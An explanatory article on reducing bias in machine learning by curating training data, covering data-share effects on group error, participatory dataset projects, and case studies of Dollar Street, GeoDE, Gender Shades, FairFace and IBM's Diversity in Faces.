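# Curated and community-built training datasets as a remedy for bias in machine learning

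## How training data produces bias and how changing the data might correct it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These examples, which make up its training dataset, may be photographs paired with the names of the objects in them, recordings paired with transcripts, or a great deal of text. Large models learn mostly from web-scraped data, which developers copy in bulk from public web pages. Such models tend to make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others, and to repeat stereotypes about them. One family of remedies changes the examples but not the learning method. Experts assemble a better collection, a program filters the existing one, or the people whom the data describe select, make or define the content themselves. Deciding what to include in a dataset and what to leave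 out is called curation, and every dataset involves some, whether or not the criteria are stated.

Training a model consists of making many small corrections to its parameters, the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an example into an output. A formula scores how far the output is from the right answer. This score is called the loss, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly in whichever direction lowers it. Ordinary training takes no account of groups. It lowers the average loss over all examples, so a group that supplies one example in 500 has roughly one five-hundredth of the influence on the parameters.

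### Rare groups and badly described ones

How much does a group's own data matter, as against data in general? Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula and fitted it to five datasets:

error for a group ≈ σ²·m^(−p) + τ²·N^(−q) + δ

Here m is the number of training examples from the group and N is the total number from all groups. The first term shrinks only as the group's own examples increase, the second shrinks as examples from any group are added, and δ is the error that remains however much data is added. How much each term matters depends on the task. When the model sorted pictures of animals and vehicles, its error for a group depended almost entirely on that group's own examples; when it predicted ratings from book reviews, the total mattered more. The fitted values were unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading them as prescriptions.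 Still, if the groups differ only in size, minimizing error for the whole population requires a minority group to make up a larger share of the training data than of the population. With p = 1, a group that makes up 5% of the population should supply about 19% of the examples.

Web-scraped data are usually skewed the other way. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that most language model developers rely at least partly on Common Crawl, a series of monthly snapshots of the open web. The snapshots lean heavily towards English, and an active minority of users, disproportionately from rich Western countries, writes most web content.

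A dataset can also include a group but describe it badly. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) collects cases from earlier audits. In one dataset for detecting abusive comments, words for queer identities appeared disproportionately in text labelled "toxic". In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the categories for people included racial slurs. A model that learns to reproduce such labels also reproduces these associations. The labels come from annotators, the people who label, rate or describe items in a dataset. Paullada and colleagues stress that annotators interpret what they see, so an item may have no single true label.

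### Two harms that need separate measurements

A performance gap is a difference in a model's accuracy between groups of people, places or languages. Representational bias means that a model leaves a group out of its output or stereotypes it. Changing a dataset can reduce one of these problems while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse. For example, if a developer adds 20,000 photographs of women, nearly all of them in kitchens, a model trained on the new dataset will probably detect women in photographs more reliably, which narrows the performance gap. But an image generator trained on it will associate women with kitchens more strongly than before. Similarly, deleting every page that insults the speakers of a dialect removes a source of stereotypes, but if those pages also quoted the dialect at length, the model has less of it to learn from.

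Scarcity contributes to both harms, though. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared how strongly visual concepts appear in natural images and in the output of four image generators, and the mismatch was larger for rare concepts.

Results are usually reported as an average, which can hide a performance gap between groups. In a hypothetical test set (examples set aside to measure the model), 95% of the images show group A and 5% show group B. The model gets 90% of the A images right and 50% of the B images, so its average accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88%. That looks decent, but on a yes-or-no question the model does no better than random guessing for group B. Raising group B's accuracy to 90% would raise the average by two points. Improving group A's accuracy by about 2.1 points would do the same, so a developer who watches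 only the average has no reason to prefer closing the gap. Rolf and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data. As the groups' shares of the data varied over a wide middle range, the average loss hardly changed, while the losses for individual groups changed considerably. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis software, drew attention to such gaps by reporting results for each group separately.

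### What a small curated set can do

A second invented example shows how hard it is to repair a large collection by adding to it. In a collection of a million scraped images, 2,000 show some group, which is 0.2%. A curation project adds 20,000 more, perhaps after years of work, and raises the group's share to about 2.2% (22,000 of 1,020,000). To reach 20% by addition alone, the project would have to find 247,500 images of the group. In a scraped collection of a billion images, its 20,000 would amount to 0.002%.

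Even so, an elevenfold increase may improve accuracy considerably. In models that match images with captions, accuracy on an object rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of captions that mention it. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) plots this relationship for a thousand classes of object. If it holds, going from 2,000 to 22,000 captions improves accuracy about as much as going from 200,000 to 2.2 million. It is unclear whether the same relationship holds for groups of people.

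Developers have two main ways around the dilution, and one is to save the small dataset for late in training. Large language models are trained in stages, and the first and largest, pretraining, uses broad data. The biggest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family of language models, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), then mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data, and then post-trained on selected domains. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, is part of this late phase, and 20,000 examples can be the whole fine-tuning dataset instead of 2% of a larger one. *Olmo 3* (2025), on another open family, says that valuable but small sources may make no difference in pretraining and "are better reserved for midtraining".

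The alternative is upsampling, or training on the same items several times. Five passes over the 22,000 images bring their share to just under 10%. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports trial runs that combined the two methods by upsampling chosen sources during the last tenth of training. The gains were largest in the domains those sources covered. A developer can also leave the data unchanged and multiply the loss on the rare group's examples. Rolf and colleagues found that this helps most when the group's share is tiny, but helps less than a well-composed dataset would have.

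Repeating specialised text during training helps only up to a point. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, mixed specialised text into web text, repeated it between one and seven times, and held the total length of training constant. The models predicted unseen text of the same type best after five or six passes for mathematics and after three or four for Wikipedia and medical writing. With more passes they overfitted, matching the repeated items more closely but new ones less well. Fresh text beat an equal quantity of repeated text, and for Wikipedia the difference grew sharply after two passes. The types of text that were hardest to predict could be repeated the fewest times before results worsened. Li and colleagues did not test material from communities, but if the pattern holds there, a varied collection of conversations could usefully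 be repeated fewer times than a set of textbook exercises.

Repeating curated data may achieve nothing if the data falls below a certain share of the training mixture. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of imaginary people into web text. When the biographies formed a fifth of the mixture, a small model of 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after about 3,000 passes over each. Above roughly 30%, its recall began to climb steadily. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model of fixed size reaches a lower average loss by using its parameters to encode the common web text, until the rare material is frequent enough that encoding it reduces the loss more. The result does not make a 2.2% share worthless, because the threshold falls as models grow and because random birthplaces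 contain no pattern that web text could help a model learn. But one of their remedies, discarding part of the curated set so that each remaining fact appears more often, would be awkward for a community project.

### When a larger share changes nothing

A model does not always lack examples from the group on which it performs poorly, so adding more may not correct the bias. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned classifiers on datasets of constant size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model performed equally well on older patients whether its fine-tuning data included only older patients or none. However, a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was fine-tuned without any from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor low initial accuracy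 on that group reliably predicted whether increasing its share would help.

The distance between groups inside the model predicted how much balancing the training data would help. A classifier converts each image into a list of numbers before assigning a diagnosis. Where the lists for two groups with the same diagnosis largely overlap, examples from either group have the same effect on training. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by X-ray view or procedure raised mean group accuracy by about three percentage points.

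This is a serious qualification, since collecting data from a group costs money and exposes its members, but it does not rule out the remedy. The tasks were yes-or-no classifications, the groups were coarse (white and non-white, for instance), and the effect of a group's share of the data was up to ten times steeper when Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch. The study also covers only performance gaps, such as whether a classifier reads older patients' X-rays less accurately, and not how an image generator depicts those patients.

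### Who chooses

Hired experts can check every item against a written standard, but they or their employer set the standard. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that a small group typically decides on its own how data is collected and selected.

Filters are automatic rules or models that keep or drop items from a larger collection. They need little enough computation to run over trillions of words, and they apply the preferences of whoever picked the sample of good text to the whole collection. Ziems and colleagues describe a common filter that discards any page a small model trained on Wikipedia cannot easily predict. It keeps neutral third-person prose in standard American English but often discards text in minority dialects.

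Self-selected volunteers are a third possibility, but a project open to anyone may not attract a representative group. OpenAssistant, which collected example conversations for chatbots, drew more than 13,000 volunteers, yet Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of its annotators identified as male.

The group that a dataset represents may also choose the data itself. In *Terms of Care* (2026), disability organisations gathered sets of 400 annotated images and made all final decisions about structure and content.

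Community selection means that a group of users, volunteers or speakers chooses content through votes, nominations or review. In a participatory dataset, the people represented help decide its purpose, content or labels. A dataset can be community-selected without being participatory, as when volunteers vote on pictures of a country that none of them has visited.

People can also participate to different degrees, from supplying items such as voice recordings to a project that others designed, to deciding what the dataset is for. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) places projects on a scale that runs from consulting people to including them, collaborating with them, and finally letting them own the process. It found that of 80 research projects that reported participatory methods, on AI systems of all sorts, only 8 involved participants in shaping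 the system's scope and purpose. In 74, the project leaders picked the participants.

Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards participatory speech dataset curation*, ask the same of speech data. They praise StammerTalk, a collection of stuttered speech begun by researchers who themselves stutter, but point out that a core team designed even this project without the speakers. They also ask who is missing. Queer in AI, a network of researchers and an obvious partner for a dataset of queer speech, consists mainly of English speakers from the Global North. The work is also slow, and *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) found that collections built through direct contact with the community were significantly smaller than those from the AI industry and its crowdsourcing. The datasets in which a group has the most say are therefore likely to be the most affected by dilution.

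*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, built from public documents. Participants helped formulate the problem in 85 projects, collect data in 37, train the model in 16 and develop it in 9 (a project can count more than once). The atlas classes 39 projects as community-led, a more favorable result than Delgado and colleagues reported. But Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, so the difference is not evidence of progress since 2023.

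The atlas is itself a curated collection, and it has a familiar bias toward North America and Europe, which account for 65 entries, compared with 16 for Africa. Mushkani relied mainly on English and German web sources and calls the result a "map of documented legibility". A project with a funder to report to and a communications department is easier to find than a local one with neither.

### What would show that the remedy works

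If a model improves after a developer adds a curated dataset, the improvement may come simply from having more data, since in Rolf and colleagues' formula data from any group can lower the error for every group. A fair comparison needs a second model trained on the same amount of other data, so that only the content differs. Results must be reported for each group, because an average like the 88% figure can hide differences between groups. They should also cover groups the dataset was not meant to help, because in a dataset of fixed size, increasing some groups' share reduces the share left for others.

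The test set should come from a different source than the training data, because items from one source share incidental features that a model can exploit. Paullada and colleagues cite pneumonia detectors that relied on marks peculiar to particular hospitals' X-rays. A test on images from the same hospitals would never reveal this. They also describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet by its original procedure. The new collection had different properties, largely because of how the rebuilders combined several annotators' answers into one label. A curated dataset can have the same problem when its makers also write the test, since a high score may mean only that the model agrees with them. This makes it valuable to have an outside check such as Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from rich and poor homes.

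Someone has to examine a model's output to assess representational bias, because no accuracy figure measures it. They need to check who appears when a request names no group, what roles those people have, and whether people from a given group recognise themselves in the result.

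## Photographs of household objects from rich and poor homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday things, such as stoves, beds and toothbrushes, in homes whose incomes differ by a factor of more than 700. The Swedish foundation Gapminder started it to teach people how others live. In 2022, researchers and engineers turned it into a dataset for image-recognition models. They reported that training on it almost removed the difference in accuracy between rich and poor homes.

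Such models usually learn from collections of images that come mostly from rich countries. *No Classification without Representation* (2017) examined ImageNet and Open Images, a set of about nine million web photographs, and concluded that neither may be varied enough for use across the developing world. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) quotes that audit as finding that six countries, all in North America and Europe, supplied 60% of the images. Newer collections are far larger, but their images are still unevenly spread across countries. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examined images of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in three of these collections, using a language model to find place names in the English captions. Of the images that could be placed, 48.0% came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada,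 3.8% from Africa and 1.8% from South America. Countries with richer economies tended to have more images (a correlation of 0.82).

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six object recognition systems on Dollar Street's photographs of household objects. All six were less accurate on photographs from poor homes, with a gap of about 10% between households with incomes below $50 a month and those with incomes above $3,500. They were also about 15 percentage points less accurate on objects from Somalia or Burkina Faso than on objects from the United States.

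### How Gapminder found the homes

Anna Rosling Rönnlund, who invented Dollar Street, documented the first homes in 1999. One was her mother's house in Sweden and another belonged to a family in the Dominican Republic, as she recalls on Gapminder's *Dollar Street* pages. She pictured the world as a single street, with the poorest household at one end and the richest at the other.

Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Dollar Street Dataset* how Gapminder collected the photographs. It advertised for photographers on international websites, took suggestions from friends and colleagues, and approached a few people whose earlier work it knew. Some photographers were professionals and some were volunteers. Gapminder used demographic and health surveys to set criteria for choosing families. The photographers then approached families, often with a local "fixer" who helped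 gather figures on income and consumption. They spent up to a day in each home and photographed up to 289 topics. Although the procedure was careful, the families are not a random sample, because they had to be fairly easy to find and willing to let a stranger photograph their home.

The income listed for each home is an estimate of consumption. If a family eats rice it has grown, the value of the rice counts. Gapminder divides the household's total by its number of "adult equivalents" (1 for the head, 0.5 for each further adult, 0.3 for each child) and adjusts for differences in prices between countries. A couple with one child who consume $900 a month therefore appear at $500. Gapminder's *How the Household’s Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated* warns that the true figure might easily be 25% higher or lower, and that the estimates for poor homes are less accurate. The families gave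 their figures to the photographer, and Gapminder corrected some that looked wrong by checking them against the photographs. For example, it does not list any family with a car below $240 a month. This makes the income data slightly circular, because researchers then study how income affects the recognition of objects in the same photographs. But an error of 25% matters little when the incomes range so widely.

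Each family signed a consent form stating that people in many countries would see the family's information and that the family could have its images removed at any time. Gapminder did not pay families, so that photographers could not use money to get into homes, but they could leave a small gift such as a family portrait.

MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that runs machine-learning benchmarks, prepared the dataset with the start-up Coactive AI and Harvard University. They removed records with missing information and images whose consent forms predated newer privacy law and did not meet it, then released the rest under a licence that allows commercial use. The families had agreed to appear on an educational website, and the paper's supplement, *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022), acknowledges that they "may not have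 given permission with this use case in mind". MLCommons therefore offers to remove any home on request. The dataset falls short of being participatory because the families supplied the content but did not help decide its purpose or its list of topics.

The dataset contains 38,479 images of 289 topics from 404 homes in 63 countries, with monthly incomes from $26.99 to $19,671. Half the images come from homes with incomes of $685 or less. The number of images from each country depends more on Gapminder's contacts than on population. India has 4,704 images, Canada has 45, and Colombia, with 51 million people, has more than China. Asia supplies 17,080 images, more than twice as many as America (7,702), Africa (7,516) or Europe (6,181). The paper's regional table appears to swap the figures for Asia and America, but its text and country counts support the order given here. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues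 list the absence of Australia and the rest of Oceania as a limitation, although the dataset includes 94 images from Papua New Guinea, which their country chart places under Asia.

### The fine-tuning experiment

To test existing models on the collection, Gaviria Rojas and colleagues matched 96 of the topics to the nearest of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. That left 21,536 images, which they divided 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets. All the images from one family went into the same set, so no model could score well by recognising a kitchen it had already seen. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. Seven kinds of network pretrained on ordinary image collections gave these averages:

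| Monthly income of the home | Average top-5 accuracy, pretrained models |
|---|---|
| $27–200 | 18.0% |
| $200–684 | 34.1% |
| $685–1,997 | 44.7% |
| $1,998–19,671 | 57.4% |

All seven models did better with each step up in household income. The researchers then fine-tuned one of them, a ResNet (a standard design for image recognition), on all the Dollar Street training images, which took about two hours on a cheap graphics processor. This nearly eliminated a performance gap of 39 points, with accuracy averaging 75.0% and about the same in every income group. IEEE Spectrum puts it at 70% or above in each.

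### Other explanations for the gain

Part of the improvement probably comes from learning how the test uses its labels rather than from seeing poor homes. The topics matched ImageNet labels only loosely. "Washing clothes" became "washing machine", "doing dishes" became "dishwasher", and six topics about lighting all became "table lamp". If a pretrained model labels a photo of someone scrubbing shirts in a basin "tub", that counts as an error. Fine-tuning trains the model to label such a scene "washing machine". It also trains the model to use only the 64 or so labels that occur, while a pretrained model may predict others from ImageNet's thousand. Both effects raise the score in every income group, but they probably help most with poor homes, where fewer of the objects fit the labels to begin with.

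The training and test photographs also came from one project, whose photographers all had the same brief, and this can make a large difference to the results. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Dollar Street with a new collection of photographs from a paid crowd. Simple classifiers were trained to recognise 13 types of object and tested on Dollar Street images. A classifier trained on GeoDE needed 3,000 images to match one trained on 250 other images from Dollar Street. Some of that twelvefold difference must come from habits of framing and labelling shared by Dollar Street's training and test images.

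The main paper has no control that varies only household income, but the supplement comes close, with four further models each fine-tuned on homes from one income quartile. The model trained on the richest homes improved greatly on them and got worse with each step down in income. The model trained on the poorest homes did the reverse. In general, a quartile gained most from photographs of homes near it in income. The four training sets shared photographers and labels and were roughly equal in size, so neither the project's style nor its labelling explains the pattern. Household income in the training photographs, or something correlated with it such as region, made a difference.

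This is the study's best evidence, but it appears only in charts without error bars. The test set was also small, with a fifth of the 404 homes, which is about 80, or 20 per quartile.

Nobody fine-tuned a model on a set of rich-home images as large as the full training set, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 18% to about 75% depended on variety of income. Nobody tested the fine-tuned model on photographs of poor homes from outside the project, or checked whether it could still recognise ImageNet's pictures. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues write that the result confirms that other models would probably benefit too, but they fine-tuned only the ResNet. Training a quartile model on poor homes alone reversed the performance gap, so a curated dataset that covers only the neglected group can create a new one.

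### A hand labelled "toothbrush"

Gapminder chose the topics based on its own analysis of what best shows everyday life at different incomes. The list includes "dishwasher", "mosquito protection", "celebrity posters" and "next big thing you are planning to buy". Photographers looked for the same topics everywhere, so where people clean their teeth with their fingers, the photograph shows a bare hand and is tagged "hand palm" and "toothbrush".

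This follows from the project's purpose. Time's *This Designer Wants to Prove the World Isn't as Divided* describes a progression in toothbrushes, from a twig or a finger to a shared plastic brush, then a brush for each person, and finally an electric one. A visitor to the website understands that the hand does the job of a toothbrush, but a model has only the tag and learns to classify the hand as a toothbrush. The arrangement also describes poor homes by their versions of things that richer homes have. An object with no counterpart on the list is included under another object's name, if at all.

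Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, relabelled the photographs to find out how often this happens. Averaged across topics, the label did not match the visible object in 38.25% of images. Clay pots and cooler boxes were labelled "refrigerator", and a piece of charcoal from Malawi was labelled "toothpaste". The figure is rough because language and image models identified most of the objects and judged the mismatches, and such models are weakest on photographs from these homes. The researchers then searched the label lists of well-known datasets for the 100 objects that had turned up least often, such as calabashes and earthen pots. ImageNet's list had 8 of them, GeoDE's had none, and Dollar Street's had only 5, even though its photographs show these objects.

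Better labels can narrow the gap without any new photographs or training. Nwatu and colleagues prompted CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, with "an object that provides a place to sleep" instead of "a bed". Describing objects by their function reduced the difference in recall (the share of the right images that the model finds) between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points. However, overall recall fell. For example, a prompt for objects that clean dishes returned pictures of dishes. Giving both the name and the function worked better, with marked gains for poor homes and slight losses for rich ones.

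A test by Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, suggests that the odd labels do not simply reflect local usage that outsiders fail to understand. The annotators, who were Indonesian, rejected the label on 18.1% of the images they examined. A second group, from six countries, then looked at the disputed images. Annotators from the region of the photograph rejected the label 49.1% of the time, about as often as those from elsewhere (46.8%).

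### Paying a crowd for photographs

More people chose what to photograph for GeoDE. Ramaswamy and colleagues hired the data company Appen, which paid more than 4,500 workers to photograph objects around them. The dataset has 61,940 images of 40 types of object, spread almost evenly over Africa, the Americas, Europe and three parts of Asia. The images cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in all, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a billion images, the scale of the largest web-scraped datasets, would cost more than a billion dollars.

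GeoDE's training experiment was better controlled than Dollar Street's. It compared two models, each trained on 38,353 images using the same frozen network, which had already learned general visual features from unlabelled photographs. One training set came entirely from ImageNet, and the other replaced 29,820 of its images with GeoDE images of the same kinds of objects. Adding the GeoDE images raised average accuracy on GeoDE's own test images from 66.9% to 87.8% and reduced the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa from 7.2 to 3.3 percentage points.

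Ramaswamy and colleagues also used Dollar Street as an outside check. Accuracy on 13 types of object rose from 60% to 69%, a much smaller and more believable gain. Light fixtures went from 36% to 63% and cleaning equipment from 19% to 36%, but dustbins fell from 76% to 68%, stoves from 89% to 85% and medicine from 80% to 78%. The results are not broken down by income, so they don't show which income groups the new data helped.

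A further experiment separates the effect of geography from that of photographic style. The researchers swapped in GeoDE images from one region at a time and tested the model on both that region and Europe. Accuracy rose in both places, so some of the benefit came from the way the crowd took its pictures. It rose more in the region that supplied the images, and that extra gain is due to geography. Training on local data alone may even work better than training on the full dataset. Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *DataS3*, trained models on GeoDE for use in a single country. Training on all 53,000 images gave 89% accuracy in both Indonesia and Nigeria, while training only on images from the surrounding region gave 92% in Indonesia (about 2,900 images) and 91% in Nigeria (about 2,600).

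GeoDE also reflects only what people with a smartphone and an Appen account photographed. Most of the African images come from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, because Appen had workers there. The researchers, not the workers, chose the 40 types of object. When they received too few photographs of stoves, they clarified the definition to "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction", which excludes the wood and charcoal fires that Dollar Street also labels as stoves. That might be why accuracy on Dollar Street's stoves fell, though Ramaswamy and colleagues do not test this.

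### What goes wrong in photographs from poor homes

Gustafson and colleagues tried to find out which features of a photograph cause the errors. For each type of object they picked three typical images, normally those that a standard model had recognised with the most confidence. Annotators then marked how each of about 14,000 Dollar Street images differed from these, choosing from 16 factors such as colour, pose and background. For each factor the researchers calculated an error ratio:

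error ratio = (share of errors with the factor − share of all images with it) / share of all images with it

A ratio of 1 means that the factor is twice as common among a model's mistakes as among images in general. For CLIP, the ratio was 0.88 for texture and 0.76 for occlusion, where something blocks part of the object. In low-income homes, the texture ratio reached 1.7, and darkness was also a leading factor. Annotators marked texture as a difference in 10.2% of images from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. Other network designs had similar weaknesses. Neither image resolution nor the number of ImageNet examples of an object explained much.

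These are associations, as Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge, and the method measures distance from images that a model already classifies easily. A sofa marked for its texture may be a kind of sofa missing from the model's training data. They tested one remedy, a model trained to rely less on texture. It correctly classified 29.3% of low-income images marked for texture, against 25.2% for an ordinary model. Fixing texture alone will not close the gap, because only a tenth of low-income images carry that mark and the gain raises accuracy across all low-income images by about 0.4 points.

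The findings also show a weakness in GeoDE. Its instructions asked for a well-lit scene and a single, unblocked object that filled at least a quarter of the frame. Workers who followed them would leave out two of the conditions most associated with errors in poor homes. Rules that make photographs clear and easy to label can exclude the difficult examples that models should learn from.

Researchers now use Dollar Street mainly as a test set, including for data filters, and the accuracy gap between richer and poorer households has persisted through several generations of models. *STAMP* (2026), which compares network designs on a 1,600-image version, found that better designs improve accuracy at all income levels, but more for richer households. The poorest household in that version lives on $210 a month, so the version excludes everyone in the original's bottom quartile.

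Although Dollar Street can help narrow a performance gap, it could make representational bias worse. *GeoDiv* (2026) examined pictures of 16 countries from four image generators and found that the pictures consistently show India, Nigeria and Colombia as poor and badly maintained. In Gustafson and colleagues' count of about 22,000 Dollar Street images, 55% of the African images show low-income homes and 7% show high-income ones. Half of the European images show high-income homes, and none show low-income ones. An image generator trained on these photographs would probably show most African kitchens as poor.

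## Face datasets balanced by sex, skin tone and country

Face-analysis software finds faces in pictures, compares them, or guesses attributes such as age and sex. Many of the datasets that researchers use to train it show celebrities, politicians and other people who often appear in the media, most of them white. One remedy is to balance a dataset by including roughly equal numbers of faces from each group. The makers of Dollar Street could sort homes by estimated income, but to balance faces, someone has to decide which groups exist and who belongs to them.

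### A test set of parliamentarians

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined commercial programs that label a face male or female. Existing test sets had too few darker-skinned women to show how well such programs worked for them. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4% in Adience, a benchmark for classifying age and sex. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with a high share of women in parliament and with populations towards the darker or lighter end of the range of skin colour. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

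Three annotators, including the two researchers, judged each member's sex from name, title and appearance. A dermatologist assigned each member a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The scale is skewed towards light skin, since three of its six types can describe people seen as white.

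The table gives the share of each group that three commercial programs assigned to the wrong sex. Face++ is a Chinese company.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Face++ did best on darker-skinned men and worst on darker-skinned women. Reporting results by skin type alone would have averaged the two groups and hidden the difference between them.

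Poorer photographs from some African parliaments might have caused the errors, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits had consistent lighting and poses. In this subset, Microsoft's classifier made errors only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them. The subset had about 154 darker-skinned women but only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the perfect score for lighter-skinned women is weak evidence.

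The audit could not establish the cause because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that darker skin was correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in that data. To test the effect of training data, researchers had to train the same model on different sets of faces.

### Training on balanced faces

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built the *FairFace* dataset from a large collection of openly licensed images on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Annotators labelled a random sample of 7,125 faces by race, and the researchers used these labels to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photographs. They then adjusted how many images they took from each country to keep white faces from dominating, and eventually stopped taking any from the United States and Europe. The dataset has 108,501 faces in seven groups: White,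 Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

Three crowd workers labelled the race, sex and age group of each face, and the researchers kept a label if at least two of them agreed on it. If all three differed, the researchers sent the image to three more workers and discarded it if those three all differed too. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every image where the model's label differed from the workers'.

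Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same network separately on FairFace and on each of three older datasets, then tested each model on about 21,000 faces from three other sources. The faces appeared in tweets from France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, in news photographs, and in pictures of protests and other events. The table shows how often each model classified sex correctly, averaged over the three sources.

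| Training dataset | Faces | Women | Men | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 | 95.0% | 95.9% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| FairFace, reduced | 9,000 | 92.1% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 92.1% |
| UTKFace | 20,000 | 84.3% | 93.1% | 91.0% | 88.7% |
| LFWA+ | 13,000 | 62.0% | 94.3% | 85.0% | 81.5% |
| CelebA | 200,000 | 94.7% | 82.9% | 88.4% | 85.3% |

Training on 9,000 FairFace images gave better overall accuracy than training on CelebA's 200,000, so dataset size does not explain the result. Accuracy improved for white faces as well as for other groups. The differences were largest in small groups. The LFWA+ model classified only 43.2% of Black women correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing, while the FairFace model classified 91.7% correctly. The FairFace model was least accurate for East Asian men, at 87.3%.

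This is stronger evidence than Dollar Street's fine-tuning experiment, because the test photographs came from outside the project. It is less clear how much of the gain came from racial balance. FairFace consists mainly of ordinary people's snapshots, while CelebA shows celebrities and LFWA+ comes from newspapers, so the datasets also differ in style. A model trained on an unbalanced sample of the same Flickr photographs would have separated the effects of balance and style, but Kärkkäinen and Joo did not report one. Compared with UTKFace, the gap between women and men narrowed more than the gap between white and non-white people, although most of the older datasets they examined were already 40% to 60% male.

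### Categories assigned by onlookers

Crowd workers assigned the race labels in FairFace from photographs, and the people pictured were not asked how they describe themselves. Kärkkäinen and Joo started with the US census categories, split up the Asian group, and treated Latino as a race that onlookers can recognise from a face. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few examples. Their results cast doubt on some of these decisions. The full model's race predictions matched the crowd workers' labels for 92.8% of white faces but only 37.6% of Southeast Asian and 24.7% of Latino faces. A shortage of examples probably does not explain the Latino figure, which was slightly higher (28.1%) with only 9,000 training images. It is more likely that the category does not correspond to a consistent appearance.

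The rule for settling disagreements removes faces that annotators cannot assign to a group, so people who fit none of the seven groups well, perhaps including many of mixed ancestry, are the most likely to be missing.

Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because racial categories change between countries and over time, and people in the same category can have very different skin tones. Kärkkäinen and Joo objected that lighting changes how dark a face looks, and that skin colour cannot distinguish East Asian from white faces. The better choice depends on which errors are suspected. Skin type is useful for finding errors caused by a camera that underexposes dark skin, but a test set balanced by skin type could leave out East Asians without anyone noticing.

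A dataset is also balanced only across the groups its makers counted. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merged FairFace's nine age groups into five and found that the dataset was imbalanced across race and the new age groups.

### A million photographs without consent

In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of nearly a million Flickr photographs labelled with facial measurements rather than races. *Diversity in Faces* (2019) describes ten coding schemes, which cover features such as distances and ratios between points on the face, symmetry, skin colour, and predictions of age and sex.

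In March 2019 NBC News drew attention to the fact that the pictures in IBM's dataset came from Flickr. Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) reported that neither the photographers nor the people shown had expressly agreed to this use. The photographers had chosen Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a picture without paying, but many had never imagined this kind of reuse, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI* described one picture of two parents eating ice cream with their toddlers. IBM replied that the dataset was for research on accuracy and fairness, not commercial products, and offered to remove photographs.

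FairFace drew on the same Flickr collection. Kärkkäinen and Joo used only images whose licences allowed commercial use and adaptation, but the photographer grants such a licence, so it does not show that the person photographed agreed.

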